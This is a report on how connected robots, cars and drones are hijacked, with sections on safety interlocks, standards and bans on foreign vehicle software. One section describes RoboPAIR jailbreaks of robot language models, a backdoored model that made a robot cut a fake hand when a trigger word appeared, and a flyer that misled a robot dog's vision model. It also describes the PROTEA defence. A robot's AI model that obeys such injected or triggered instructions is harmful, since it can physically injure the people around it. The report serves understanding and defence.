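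The database has 255 entries about robots. In 167 of them, an attacker on the network would need neither a login nor any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes.

The group judged that 81 of the 255 robot flaws, or 32%, could seriously affect physical safety. It stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks. The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and a description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory as organisers of the group's hacking village. VicOne sells security testing to robot makers and promotes a service for evaluating how a hack could make a robot dangerous (VicOne, 2026). The rating may still be fair, but it needs an independent check because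 the people who made it have a commercial reason to find danger.

The figures count flaws, so they do not show how many robots are vulnerable. A flaw in one discontinued toy counts the same as a flaw in every G1.

### Finding flaws with AI

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave part of the search for flaws to CAI, an AI hacking agent made by Alias Robotics. They tested it on a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. CAI received only access to each robot and its name, then looked for connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote attacks. Human operators guided it and intervened for safety when its tests reached the manufacturers' servers.

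Together they found 38 flaws in about 7 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours without the tool, and that three copies of the tool working at once could have finished in about 3 hours.

The claim about time saved is the weakest part of the study, because the team did not run a controlled comparison. The 7 hours are approximate, and the 33 are an estimate. In the one human-led test the paper mentions, an outside team working on the exoskeleton got similar results in about 5 hours, less than half the average of 11 hours per robot that the estimate implies. The paper also says that finding the flaws would once have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours even if several specialists shared the work.

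Three of the 38 flaws are less certain than the rest. The team identified two in the exoskeleton by reading its software but did not produce a working attack. It saw the third, in the window cleaner's cloud service, only once and could not reproduce it. The team rated the severity of the flaws itself, and most of its members work for the company that makes the tool. These limits don't cast doubt on the other 35 flaws, but they are a reason to treat the speed as a rough guide.

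The lawnmower gave the widest access. Every mower of this model contained the same login for the company's server, where the tool found 267 connected machines and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The study does not report moving a stranger's mower. The team successfully sent the window cleaner commands to move, spray water and reset. An attacker up to about 70 metres away might be able to make it fall from a window by switching off its suction. The exoskeleton accepted connections from any nearby device and exposed commands for its motors, but the team did not confirm a suspected flaw that might reverse the motors' movement. The exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

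IOActive, one of whose researchers was a co-author, concludes that the expertise needed to attack robots is no longer a barrier. The company has a commercial interest because it sells security testing, but other work supports its conclusion. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI. Many robot flaws are logic errors, such as Unitree's failure to check who owned a robot. Older automated tools tend to miss these errors because they look for crashes, which logic errors rarely cause. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known errors of this type when given the software and no hints. An outsider would usually have to extract a robot's software before giving it to a model, but the manufacturer already has it and could search first.

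### Misleading a robot's language model

Some robots use a language model to turn a spoken or written request into a plan. If someone asks for a sliced apple, the plan might be to find the apple, move it to a board, position the knife and cut. An attacker who manipulates the model can redirect the robot without breaking into its computer.

In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania automated this with a program called RoboPAIR. One language model wrote requests to get around the robot's safeguards against doing harm, and another scored the answers. The program also checked that the robot could carry out each answer, then used the results to write a better request. The team tested it on a simulated driving system, a wheeled robot and a Unitree Go2, and reported a success rate of 100%. The language models controlling those robots are now several generations old. Using such requests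 to make one's own robot do something dangerous is also misuse rather than hijacking.

An attacker could instead tamper with the model before the robot's maker installs it. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York trained a language model to behave normally until a request contained a secret trigger word. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes a test in which they included the trigger in a request to cut an apple, and the robot cut a fake hand instead. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says many robotics companies use models trained by someone else, so they might unknowingly install a tampered one.

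Printed words can also mislead a robot that reads what its camera sees. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, VicOne showed a robot dog that made a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and took up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* ("a single flyer can make a robot throw punches"), a researcher then put a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists. VicOne had trained the dog's model itself and taught it the fighting response, so the flyer only made the robot choose the wrong response. If a robot had more skills, an attacker would have more actions to choose from.

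Misdirection comes closer to tasking than most break-ins, because the robot uses its own planning and skills to carry out the attacker's order, as in the Binghamton test, where nobody had to guide the knife. The attacker is still limited to what the robot can already do, and someone has to say the trigger word or put the flyer where the camera will see it.

The Binghamton team has also built a defence called PROTEA, in which a second language model checks a plan before the robot acts. It tracks how each step changes the surroundings, because steps that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a robot might put someone's lifesaving medicine in a box and later throw the box away. But the second model could make mistakes too, or be fooled by the same tricks. PROTEA would also do little against an attack like Laflamme's, because someone who controls the robot's computer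 can send orders to the motors without using a language model.

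## Interlocks, manual overrides and other safety layers

An attacker who controls a robot's computer, as Laflamme did with the G1, can switch off any protection that runs on that computer. Whether anything else can still stop the robot depends on its design. Most designers were guarding against accidents, but some of their precautions also work against hijackers.

Functional safety, the engineering practice of keeping a machine safe when parts of it fail, relies on several kinds of protection. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven can't run with its door open. A plausibility check compares a command or sensor reading with other information and rejects it if the two are inconsistent. An emergency stop halts the machine when someone presses a button, and a manual override lets a person present overrule the machine's computer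 or disconnect it.

The safety layers that would help against a hijacker are the ones that still work when the hijacker has complete control of the machine's main computer.

### Applying the test

Pressing a hard-wired stop button breaks a circuit and cuts power to the motors, whatever the computer is doing. Another button that looks the same may only send the computer a request to stop, which a hijacker can make the computer ignore.

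A mechanical steering column still works when an attacker controls the car's software, because it physically connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. But the power-steering motor also turns those wheels, so the driver may have to steer against it. Carmakers usually limit the motor's force during lane keeping so that the driver can overpower it, but an attacker who rewrote the steering computer's software might be able to remove that limit.

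Hydraulic brakes protect a driver from a hijacked touchscreen computer, but not always from a hijacked brake computer. The pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes without needing a computer. However, a car with anti-lock brakes also has computer-controlled valves that release the pressure when a wheel skids. Koscher's team released a sedan's brakes by sending false messages to the brake computer.

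A speed limit in the main computer's software won't stop an attacker who can change that software. A limit in a separate computer can hold for longer, as the Jeep's low-speed limits did after Miller and Valasek took over the head unit.

A drone's no-fly zones can also fail. They are stored as a map in the drone's own software, and some of the flaws that Schiller and colleagues found could have let an attacker remove them. False satellite signals can defeat the zones without changing the software, by giving the drone the wrong position. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing most of its zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

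### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, ISO 13849 covers the control systems of machinery, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Under all four, designers identify hazards, judge how serious each is, and provide more reliable protection against the more serious ones.

Under ISO 26262, engineers decide how strict a car's safety requirements must be by rating how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour of use, equivalent to less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous running. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety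 of its humanoid robot Digit*, the safety controller in Digit, an American warehouse humanoid, has safety functions that meet level d.

Such figures describe how often parts break by chance, but an attacker chooses what fails and when. Suppose a robot has two safety controllers, each out of order for one hour in every thousand. If they fail independently, both will be out of order at the same time for one hour in a million. But if they run the same flawed software, an attacker who knows the flaw can disable both at any time, so the second controller adds almost no protection.

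The other ratings have the same problem. A steering fault that is dangerous only on a mountain bend may get a low rating because cars spend little time there, but a hijacker can wait until the car reaches one. Messages between safety devices can have a similar weakness. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit sends safety signals over its internal network using a special protocol. Protocols of this kind generally add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect random corruption. Unless the calculation uses a secret key, an attacker can forge a message and calculate the correct checksum for it.

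The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already advised designers to analyse security threats if a deliberate attack was foreseeable. The robot safety standard ISO 10218 went further in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists among the changes new requirements for cybersecurity, to the extent that it affects robot safety. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition also treats a robot's ordinary stop control as a safety function, so reliability requirements no longer apply only to the emergency stop. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that every robot maker has gaps to close before the old edition is withdrawn, probably in spring 2027.

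The revision doesn't cover many of the robots that researchers have hijacked. ISO (2025) excludes military robots, household robots and robots that serve the public, so it doesn't apply to a robot vacuum or a soldier's Vision 60. Research has also been slow to connect safety and security. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

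### Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave patients massive overdoses that killed or seriously injured them. Nobody had attacked the machine, but the accidents are relevant because its makers had replaced protections that would pass the main-computer test with ones that fail it.

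The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target, using a beam roughly 100 times stronger than in electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and other parts into place. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam hit the patient almost directly.

Earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient. *System Safety*, an online case study, explains that the Therac-25's designers gave the software complete control and removed many of the hardware interlocks. In two accidents in Texas in 1986, an operator corrected a treatment setting quickly and the software missed part of the change. The cause of an accident in Washington state the following year was a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip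 its check of the turntable.

The Therac-20's software also contained the error behind the Texas accidents. When users triggered it, the hardware interlocks blew fuses and the patients were unharmed. This is close to a natural experiment, since the same error killed patients on the Therac-25. A hijacker with full control of both machines' software could likewise have harmed patients this way only on the Therac-25.

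The repairs to the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine included a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent of the software, so it would have protected against an intruder as well as a software error. But manufacturers don't seem to have learned a lasting lesson. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

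### Triton

A separate safety computer should still work if an attacker takes over the main computer, but the attacker may be able to reach it too. In 2017 attackers reached the safety computers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery using malware known as Triton or Trisis.

The refinery had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that halts the process if conditions become unsafe and is separate from the controllers that run the plant. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the malware tried to reprogram these safety controllers. Attackers who only wanted to stop the refinery would not have needed to disable its safety system. They may have been preparing to cause an accident that the system would have prevented, although they never got that far.

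The controllers ran the same program on several processors and checked that the copies agreed. The attackers' changes failed this check, so the system shut the process down. This happened twice, in June and August, according to an article reposted by InfoSec News. The owners blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second.

*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, concluded that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's controllers. In January 2018, however, Schneider said that the malware had exploited a flaw in an older version of the controllers' software. Staff could have blocked reprogramming by turning a physical key switch on the controllers, which an attacker on the network cannot overcome, but the switch had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming.

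So a safety controller has to reject new instructions from the computers it supervises, even if it is a separate computer. Default passwords left the safety controller in the MiR factory carts similarly exposed.

The refinery's system at least failed safely, by shutting down. If a machine shuts down when its safety checks disagree, an attacker gains only the lowest degree of control, which is the ability to stop it. A shutdown can still be expensive, and it would be a poor response in an aircraft. The refinery's shutdown also depended partly on the attackers' mistake, since a program that passed the check would not have caused one.

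### Cars without a mechanical backup

In a car with steer-by-wire, the steering wheel has no physical connection to the road wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns it, and computers control how far a motor turns the road wheels. Airliners have used a similar arrangement for decades, but with trained pilots and much more testing.

The Infiniti Q50, an early steer-by-wire car, kept a steering column that a clutch could reconnect if the electronics failed. Newer steer-by-wire cars leave out the column. Global China EV's *China's new regulation enabling steer-by-wire to take effect in July 2026* says that the ET9, made by the Chinese company Nio, has no mechanical backup. Since 1 July 2026, China has treated a mechanical steering link as optional in all new designs, according to All About Industries' *China approves steer-by-wire*.

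Carmakers duplicate the electronics instead. Mercedes-Benz says its new EQS has two signal paths, and if the steering fails completely, the car can still change direction by turning its rear wheels and braking individual wheels. Consumer Reports says the steering motors and sensors are duplicated too. These precautions help against a broken wire or a dead motor. But if a hijacker could change the steering command before it split into two paths, both would carry the same false command. The rear-wheel and braking fallback also depends on computers.

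China's rules for steer-by-wire also focus on failures. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 17675-2025* (2025), a passenger car whose steering loses its electricity supply must still be able to make 18 lane changes within 90 seconds at about 20 kilometres per hour. Buses and lorries must manage nine. This gives a driver time to get off the road. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Steering Released, Effective July 1* describes the electronic requirements as meant to prevent unreasonable risks from malfunctions, but a hijacked steering system may have power and no malfunction.

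Brakes are changing in the same way. In some brake-by-wire systems, electric motors press the pads, and no hydraulic fluid connects them to the pedal. *Concept of an Electromechanical Brake-by-Wire System for Battery-Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that such brakes respond faster than hydraulic ones and can stop the pads from dragging on the disc. Hurd (2026), in *The First Modern Car Without Hydraulic Brakes Is Headed to Production*, reported in May that a system from the Italian supplier Brembo was going into a production car. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto planned to put both steer-by-wire and fully electric brakes in its L9 Livis, according to All About Industries' *Li Auto combines steer-by-wire and brake-by-wire*. In such a car, the steering wheel and brake pedal only send signals to computers, which control the steering and brakes.

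The brake and steering computers in such cars may be better protected than those in older cars. But if an attacker reaches those computers, the driver has no controls that work without them.

Zoox, an Amazon company, runs robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla designed its Cybercab without them. Passengers can ask a robotaxi to pull over, but the request normally goes to the computer that is driving. A hard-wired stop button in the cabin would still work if that computer were hijacked, but a sudden loss of power in fast traffic would be dangerous, and passengers might press the button as a joke.

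### Stopping a humanoid

Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the emergency stop. This makes cutting the power, the simplest protection against a hijacker, harder to use near people.

A category 0 stop removes power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has halted and then removes power. The humanoid robot Digit uses a category 1 stop so that it can halt without falling. Software has to balance the robot while it stops, and a hijacker who controlled that software could ignore the stop command. Other machinery commonly has a timer in the safety controller that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. With such a timer, a hijacker would keep control of a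 humanoid for a few more seconds at most, but the robot might fall when the power was cut.

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models of Agility's robot Digit had to work behind physical barriers. A strong enough barrier protects people no matter who controls the robot. But Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own set of plexiglass walls.

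Digit 5, which Agility introduced in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It uses cameras, other sensors and AI to detect people, then moves away, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds, up from about 35 for its predecessor, so failing to detect someone could have serious consequences.

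Whether this new protection would survive a hijacking depends on how well Agility has separated it from the rest of the robot. Digit has a dedicated safety controller, but its system for detecting people uses a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that combines AI computing and safety functions. These functions can share a platform and still be well isolated from each other. In June 2026, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the platform to see whether it was ready for functional safety certification, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026). A certificate would be good evidence that the system handles faults, but weaker evidence that it would resist someone who had taken over the AI software.

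Standards for such robots are unfinished. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. An international draft, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover robots that need active control to keep their balance. Novanta, a company that is helping to write the draft, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the final version may not appear until 2028. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* (2026) says that China has already moved ahead with its own humanoid standards.

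According to ISO, the international draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. The draft would therefore not cover a G1 in someone's home, even though the robot is just as prone to fall there and the person beside it would be much less prepared.

Stopping a robot in the middle of a task can also be dangerous. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should decide in advance how a robot will stop when it loses permission to act. A robot holding a heavy part over someone, for example, should not let go. But a procedure that the robot itself must carry out is of little use once a hijacker controls the robot, so the designer still needs a cruder way to stop it as a last resort.

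### Which machines are becoming easier to stop

Factory robots are probably becoming easier to stop. They usually have a hard-wired stop and trained people nearby, and the revised ISO 10218 adds security requirements to an already strict standard. More warehouse robots are getting independent safety controllers. Some professional drones have similar protection, because European rules for certain types require a way to end the flight that works independently of the autopilot.

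Requiring signed software keeps an intruder from changing the code on the computers that enforce safety limits. It works only if those computers also reject dangerous commands, since an attacker may otherwise not need to change the code.

Signed software and better separation between a car's systems are making it harder for an attacker to get from the touchscreen to the brakes, but steer-by-wire and fully electric brakes leave the driver with less mechanical backup if an attack succeeds. People in a robotaxi without a steering wheel have even less control, so stopping it depends on the company or on someone physically blocking its way.

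Humanoids are becoming harder to stop safely as they leave their enclosures and lift heavier loads. A person can still easily disable one by cutting its power, if they can reach the switch or battery. Reaching it is fairly easy on a small laboratory robot, but could be dangerous on a large one that is moving towards them.

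## Security rules and bans on foreign vehicle software

Governments regulate the security of connected machines in two ways. Some laws require every maker to design its products securely, wherever the company is based. Others ban products linked to particular countries, especially China, even if those products are secure.

Secure-design rules aim to stop outsiders from breaking into vehicles. They do little about a maker that misuses its own access, because a harmful update from the maker would carry a valid signature and pass the car's checks. Bans address that danger, since a rival government could order a company under its control to stop or tamper with the cars it has sold abroad. But bans do little to prevent break-ins at companies that are still allowed to sell. Researchers have taken over Jeeps and Teslas remotely and sent commands to Kias and Subarus through company websites, and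 no American ban applies to any of these brands.

### Rules for every maker

The main secure-design rule for cars is UN Regulation 155. The EU has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Before selling a model, the maker must show an approval authority that it has a system for managing security risks throughout a car's life and that it used this system on that model. The regulation lists threats the maker must consider, including false messages on the in-vehicle network, tampered updates and attacks through the company's own servers. After the sale, the maker must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

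Regulation 156 covers software updates and applies in the EU from the same dates. Makers must protect updates from tampering and keep a record of the approved software in each car. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous software or to a safe state.

Neither regulation explains the engineering in detail, so many makers use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published in 2021. Engineers following it list what an attacker could damage, work out how each attack could happen, rate its harm and difficulty, and decide whether to remove, reduce or accept the risk. Unlike the safety standard ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 takes account of the skill, time and equipment an attacker would need, which makes it much more useful against hijackers. The ratings are still judgements, so a maker can follow every step and accept a risk it should have removed.

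China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495, with more specific technical requirements and tests. It has applied to newly approved models since January 2026 and will extend to previously approved models in January 2028. The United States has no equivalent. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and federal cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

The clearest effect of the European rules so far is that manufacturers have stopped selling some older models. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports cars from the EU market in 2024 because their electronics did not meet the new requirements. Volkswagen dropped its small up! and said that a new electronic system would cost too much for such a cheap car. These withdrawals don't show that the remaining cars are harder to hijack, and there seems to be no public study comparing cars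 approved under Regulation 155 with older ones.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers robots and many consumer drones, but not cars and certified aircraft, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This also applies to products already on the market. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to ensure new products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, provide security updates (normally for at least five years) and give researchers a way to report problems. Under these requirements, Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker that told researchers it was not pursuing such reports, could not lawfully take that position on new products in Europe.

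The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines including factory robots. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This addresses hijacking more directly than a general duty to fix software, because the maker has to consider what an attacker could make the machine do. Neither law covers robots designed only for military use.

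### The American connected-vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on Chinese and Russian car technology in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that China and Russia can legally compel companies to cooperate with their security services, and that access to a car's components could let them collect data or manipulate the car remotely. The bureau adds that China has already placed malicious software in American infrastructure networks.

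The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, such as its cellular modem, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It also covers the software that lets a highly automated car drive itself. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. From model year 2027, companies with close enough ties to China or Russia may not sell any new connected cars, even if they build them in the United States.

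The bureau had first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management, but carmakers and others asked for a narrower rule. It concluded that a car's outside connections were one of the main routes to both its data and its actuators. This is reasonable for remote attacks, since the Jeep and Tesla takeovers both started with those connections. But Chinese lane-keeping software can still steer an American car, as long as the car's connection systems come from somewhere else. A hidden flaw in that software could help anyone who got in by another route.

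The rule has other gaps. It does not cover cameras, radar and laser scanners, which it treats as low-risk hardware (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*). Older Chinese software may also stay in use if no Chinese company has altered it since March 2026. This condition keeps out new Chinese code, but it also stops the people who know the software best from repairing it.

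Heavy vehicles are the most surprising omission. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025), the rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds because the supply chain for trucks and buses is complex. The bureau called the danger from those vehicles "acute" and promised a separate rule, but the Commerce Department reportedly shelved it in early 2026. A truck does far more damage than a car at the same speed, and Norwegian testers found that a Chinese manufacturer had remote access to one of its buses.

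### Volvo, Polestar and Ford

Companies can ask the Commerce Department to authorise sales of cars the rule would otherwise exclude. The Chinese carmaker Geely has a majority stake in two Swedish brands, Volvo and Polestar. Volvo Cars announced in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation, but Polestar said on 25 June that the department had refused it one, so it could not sell 2027 models in the United States. Brown (2026), in *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, reports that Polestar may sell its existing stock and will keep servicing cars.

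The department does not publish applications or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference reflects a difference in risk. Peters and her colleagues, who are specialist lawyers, wrote in July that the department had granted no individual exemptions, but Volvo's announcement contradicts this. A letter from the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) had already objected to an authorisation for a foreign carmaker with ties to China, apparently Volvo.

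Electrek's *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule* calls the refusal a dangerous precedent and notes that Polestar assembles one of its models in South Carolina. Where a car is assembled matters less if the worry is that a parent company could gain access to the software. The commercial damage was modest. The United States accounted for 6% of Polestar's retail sales in early 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Polestar to be banned from US market under Connected Vehicle Rule*.

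Ford needs an authorisation for the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China for American buyers, because workers there install the car's software. The software comes from the United States, and Ford itself is not suspected of taking orders from Beijing. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Ford had applied by June and would probably start importing the 2027 model in January.

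Someone in the factory might tamper with the software during installation. Code signing addresses this risk wherever the software is installed. A secure-design requirement might therefore provide much of the protection against tampering that a ban would, although it would not reveal an extra component hidden in the hardware.

### The bill before Congress

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would turn the Commerce Department's rule into law and extend it. Its sponsors in the House and Senate announced an agreement on the text in early December 2026. As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). The House may vote in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill would then need Senate approval and the signature of President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers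 to build cars in America.

According to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), the House version of the bill would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and bar vehicles designed or made mainly in any of the four countries from 1 January 2027. Software restrictions would start with model year 2027 and hardware restrictions in 2030. The hardware restrictions would cover some battery electronics that the current rule leaves out. Companies would face a penalty of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each day a violation continues. The ban would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required it.

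The main dispute over earlier versions was how much Chinese ownership to allow. The bill that a Senate committee approved in July excluded any carmaker more than 15% Chinese-owned. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, reports worries that this limit would also exclude European companies and raise costs for American makers of electric cars. Mercedes-Benz, for example, could exceed the limit because the Chinese carmaker BAIC and Geely's chairman each own just under 10% of the company, though neither controls it.

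### Drones and robots

American restrictions on drones go further in one respect, because they cover drones made in allied countries as well as rival ones. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones and important drone parts. It has since made temporary exceptions for some drones that the Pentagon has vetted or that contain enough American parts. Models the FCC had already approved, including many from DJI, may still be sold and used. Federal agencies, however, generally may not buy or operate Chinese drones.

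The FCC also had to make an exception for software updates to existing drones, because its measure to protect Americans from insecure drones would otherwise have blocked security fixes.

Ground robots have far fewer restrictions. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery in September 2025, and in March 2026 senators introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. Neither step stops a private buyer from ordering a Unitree G1. American law restricts car modems most strictly and places almost no limits on those in humanoids, which is odd if the concern is a foreign maker's control over machines that can move and exert force.

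### Europe and Britain

European governments have mostly let the public buy Chinese cars but limited where the cars can go. Poland's army barred Chinese-made cars from military sites in February 2026. Britain's defence ministry reportedly kept electric cars with Chinese components away from some sensitive sites in 2025. British officials also began looking into Yutong's access to its buses after the Norwegian test. The US Senate's defence bill for 2027 would similarly ban certain foreign-linked vehicles from American military property.

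Such a ban costs little and protects against spying near the site, but it doesn't prevent a car from stopping on a public road outside.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader power. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and require companies in critical sectors to remove those suppliers' components. The Commission had connected vehicles and drones in mind, among other products. Britain's basic secure-design law for consumer devices has banned shared default passwords since April 2024, but it was never intended to regulate vehicle security.

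### The case for and against a ban

The best argument for banning foreign vehicle software is that the maker, unlike any other attacker, would not have to break into the vehicles to take control of them. Proponents also argue that governments have to act early because they could not remove millions of cars from the roads once a crisis had begun.

No state is known to have used its carmakers this way. Neither the Norwegian bus test nor the Australian demonstration on a BYD pickup revealed a case. The published reasoning for the American rule is based on what Chinese law allows and what Chinese hackers have done to other networks.

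In 2023 a group of Polish hackers reported that the train maker Newag had written software that immobilised its trains after they had spent time at competitors' workshops. Newag denies it. If the hackers are right, a maker has already used its control over vehicles against their owners. The precedent is only partial, because the motive was commercial and no state was involved. A ban on foreign software would not have prevented such a case, since Newag is in the same country as the owners.

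Supporters of a ban can reply that China would save such access for a war, which would explain why there is no record of its use. This is plausible, because stopping cars abroad would destroy China's export trade in them, and doing that for a small gain would be foolish. But the same argument would apply to any foreign product with a modem, so it doesn't help a government decide which ones to ban. Better reasons for singling out cars are that they are heavy, numerous and often moving among people.

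Trade protection is part of the motive. In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement of the December deal, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, lists "the future of American manufacturing" first among the things the bill will protect. Honda, Nissan and Stellantis, which would face less competition, welcomed the bill in statements released by the Office of Sen. Bernie Moreno (2026). The version introduced in April even counted seatbelts as connectivity hardware, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026).

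A protectionist law can still reduce a real risk, but the seatbelts suggest that other motives also shaped the bill. Tariffs had already kept almost all Chinese brands out of the United States before the rule began, so a ban adds little security there today. It is useful because it would keep those brands out if the tariffs fell or if Chinese companies built American factories.

The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate what the Senate version would cost businesses. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027, and a suppliers' association asked whether a single line of Chinese code would be enough to exclude a product. Buyers would also lose the chance to buy cheaper cars. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that Chinese brands took 14.6% of the European market in September. *Ford,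 other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, cites analysts who say the rule is already disrupting American carmakers. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but Ford's license application supports the point.

The security case for banning connectivity and driving software seems good when a rival state can command the company that supplies it, and it applies to trucks and buses at least as much as to cars. The case is much weaker for restricting a European carmaker because of a minority shareholding. A country that bans Chinese software but has no binding security rule for its own carmakers, as the United States would, addresses the threat from foreign suppliers, which is less well documented than the threat from weak security in its own carmakers' vehicles.

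### China's mandatory connection

China is making car connectivity compulsory while the United States tries to keep Chinese connections out. A Chinese standard issued on 2 July 2026 requires new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). It applies to newly approved models from January 2027.

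Remote management mostly determines whether this widens what someone could hijack. Monitoring and recording can work if the car only sends data, though its modem is still a possible way in. Remote management implies that the car also accepts commands. If these include switching off driver assistance or restricting the car, an intruder on the server that sends them could stop or disrupt a very large number of cars.

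The number of connected cars may not rise much, since most new Chinese cars with driver assistance already have a modem. The bigger change is that makers can no longer offer these cars without a modem, and owners who remove the SIM card, as Ruter suggested for its bus, may lose functions or break the rules. A common requirement could also lead many makers to build similar systems with similar flaws.

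Connectivity also has a safety benefit, because a connected car can receive a fix within days. Tesla's cars did in 2016, while Jeep owners had to install theirs from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The benefit would be greatest, and the new risk smallest, if the car accepted only a short list of remote commands and checked each one independently of the server that sent it.

### How long old vehicles stay outside the rules

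All these laws apply mainly to new products, and cars last a long time. The EU has roughly 250 million cars and buys 10 to 11 million new ones a year. About 27 million, or around a tenth of the total, have been sold since Regulation 155 began to cover all new cars in July 2024. At that pace, replacing the rest would take until the late 2040s. The United States has about 290 million cars and light trucks and buys about 16 million a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years. The last cars from before model year 2030 with Chinese modems could therefore still be in use in the late 2040s.

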